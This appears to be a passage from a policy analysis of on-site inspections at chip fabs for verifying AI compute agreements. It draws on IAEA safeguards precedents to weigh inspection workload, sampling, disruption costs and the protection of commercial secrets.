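People shed skin and fibers, so everyone who enters a cleanroom wears a coverall, hood, mask, gloves and boots. Ordinary paper, pencils and cosmetics stay outside. The closed carriers protect the wafers from a visitor in the aisle, so a trained inspector poses little more risk than a technician does. Working in a cleanroom mainly makes the count slower. If changing clothes and taking breaks leave an inspector six working hours in an eight-hour shift, reading all 10,000 positions takes 14 inspector-shifts instead of about ten.

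Cleanroom rules also give the operator plausible reasons for delay. A guard could insist on a safety course, or reject a tag reader because its plastic might shed particles or its radio might interfere with a tool. Inspectors should complete the training and get their equipment approved before the first inspection, then leave a set at the fab under seal.

Gas alarms could cause a more awkward problem, because inspectors have to leave when one sounds, even if they suspect the operator triggered it to clear the room. They could keep watching the exits from outside and leave cameras running at the manual ports. When they returned, they would draw a new sample from the list the operator had already committed to.

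Inspectors would inevitably see some of chipmakers' secrets. An experienced engineer walking through a bay could learn which machines the fab uses, how many it has and which ones have the longest queues. Former fab engineers are the best able to recognize a false explanation, but they are also the best able to understand what they see and the most likely to work for a competitor later. An agreement could bar inspectors from jobs in the industry for several years, though this would make them harder to recruit.

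INFCIRC/153, the model for IAEA safeguards agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, addresses similar concerns. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors examine the documents on the state's premises and don't take copies. The state can send escorts, provided they don't delay the inspectors. It can also reject individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals impede the inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. A country with chip fabs would probably use a similar right to reject inspectors from countries with rival chipmakers.

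The Model Additional Protocol adds "managed access", which lets a state ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, for example by covering equipment or restricting inspectors to certain routes. These arrangements must still allow the IAEA to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material or activity at the location.

In a fab, managed access could mean switching off the tools' screens, covering their control panels, and hiding product names on carriers. If inspectors chose a position in a sensitive bay, staff could bring the carrier out while a camera with a narrow field of view recorded the position. The agreement should also limit how much of the building the operator can close completely to inspectors. An operator with closed rooms that held just 40 carriers in total could hide everything the inspection is trying to find.

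### Is inspection too disruptive or too revealing?

A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and runs day and night to earn that back, so its owner has good reason to resist any inspection that stops production. The owner must also protect its process and its customers' designs, and a leak could cost it far more than a day's output. Baker found that both concerns, limiting disruption and protecting secrets, had shaped negotiations over nuclear verification. Writing in 2023, he expected states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a relatively low priority at the time.

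INFCIRC/153 gives operators strong legal protection against disruption by inspectors. Inspectors must work in a way that will "avoid hampering or delaying the construction, commissioning or operation of facilities". They may not run the plant or give orders to its staff, and must ask the operator for anything they need done. The IAEA must also avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Nuclear fuel plants do stop for physical inventories, but the operator stops them for its own count. Under similar wording, chip inspectors could not order a full stop or freeze a bay.

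Neither measure is necessary. INFCIRC/153 lists random sampling and instruments at selected points as ways to keep inspections cost-effective. Sampling reduces the loss at the reference fab from 1,667 wafers to a few. It also reduces what inspectors see, since they open about one carrier in 18. Permanent tag readers and cameras could reduce the disruption further by doing some of the work people would otherwise do on the floor.

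Continuous monitoring would reveal more about the fab than periodic inspections, however. An inspector who visits six times a year sees six days of production, whereas readers that run all year record how fast every product moves and which tools break down. To limit what inspectors learn, the data could stay on a sealed computer at the fab, and inspectors could retrieve only the records for carriers in their sample. The operator would have to trust that the computer released nothing else.

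Scher and Thiergart emphasize the opposite trade, using physical access to make up for technical methods that aren't ready. They propose this mainly for data centers, but it would also suit a fab in the first years of an agreement. Inspectors could begin with more visits and fewer instruments, then visit less often as both sides gained confidence in the equipment.

Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs, including interruptions to facilities, would be similar to or lower than the costs states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. His estimate covers rules on AI development in data centers, so it doesn't establish the cost for fabs. The amount of work does seem comparable to that of nuclear inspections. Six running counts a year would take 240 inspector-days at the reference fab. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspections at 50 man-days a year for a reactor, while the cap for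 a plant handling plutonium is at least 450.

The IAEA said in 1985 that safeguards should achieve their aim at minimum cost, but that they must also be effective and other states must be able to see that they are. The 336-carrier sample gives a 90 percent chance of detection, the bottom of the 90 to 95 percent range that the IAEA used at the time. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take about 430 carriers and 12 more hours of sorter time, which would still cost far less than stopping the fab.

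Disruption therefore rules out routinely stopping the whole fab for a count, but it is a weak objection to counting wafers while the fab runs. The secrecy objection is harder to answer, because a chipmaker can't take back what an inspector has learned.

An agreement could at least compensate operators for disruption. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA reimburses extraordinary expenses caused by its specific requests, if it agreed to do so in advance. If inspectors had to pay $33 million for a full stop, they would have a strong reason to ask for one only when a running count had left serious doubts.
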